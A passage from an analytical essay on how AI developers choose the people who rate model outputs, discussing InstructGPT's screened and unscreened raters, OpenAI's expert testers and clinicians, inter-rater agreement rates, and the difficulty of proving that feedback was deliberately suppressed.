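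Ouyang and colleagues had some evidence that their main result did not depend on the screening. They hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers without giving them the screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as strongly as the screened raters did. The unscreened raters also agreed with one another slightly more often (77% against 73%). But InstructGPT was much better at following instructions than GPT-3, so almost any group would probably have preferred it. The comparison is weaker evidence on questions where the screened raters and the rejected candidates might have differed, such as how cautious an answer should be. The researchers acknowledged this, and did not claim that they or their contractors were the right people to decide what a model should value.

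In this case the researchers decided which candidates were unreliable, and the candidates could not contest the decision. Later users could not contest it either, because the data never included the judgments of candidates who failed the test.

OpenAI has more recently described other kinds of judges. Its expert testers in April 2025 were model designers who had "internalized the Model Spec". For conversations about mental health, it drew on more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors, who wrote ideal responses and rated the safety of the models' actual responses. Professional training is a better reason than agreement with a company's researchers to trust someone's judgment of a suicidal crisis.

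Even these experts agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71–77% of the time. Chance could account for much of that agreement, since two people who each approved 70% of answers at random would agree 58% of the time. OpenAI says that measuring disagreement helps it match sound clinical judgment, but it does not say how it settled the cases on which clinicians were split, or whether any former users of GPT-4o helped define unhealthy reliance. Clinicians know a good deal about the harms of dependency, but people who had relied on the model could have told them how it had helped.

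None of these three cases shows a developer deliberately using a claim of bias to suppress feedback. Favourable numbers outweighed the testers' doubts, a decision about which models to maintain overrode the protesters' objections, and the InstructGPT researchers published their criteria. Identifying deliberate suppression would require records of which candidates a company turned away, which reward signals it reweighted after seeing the results, and what its staff said to one another at the time. OpenAI's post-mortems contain none of these records, although they disclose more about its decisions than companies usually do.
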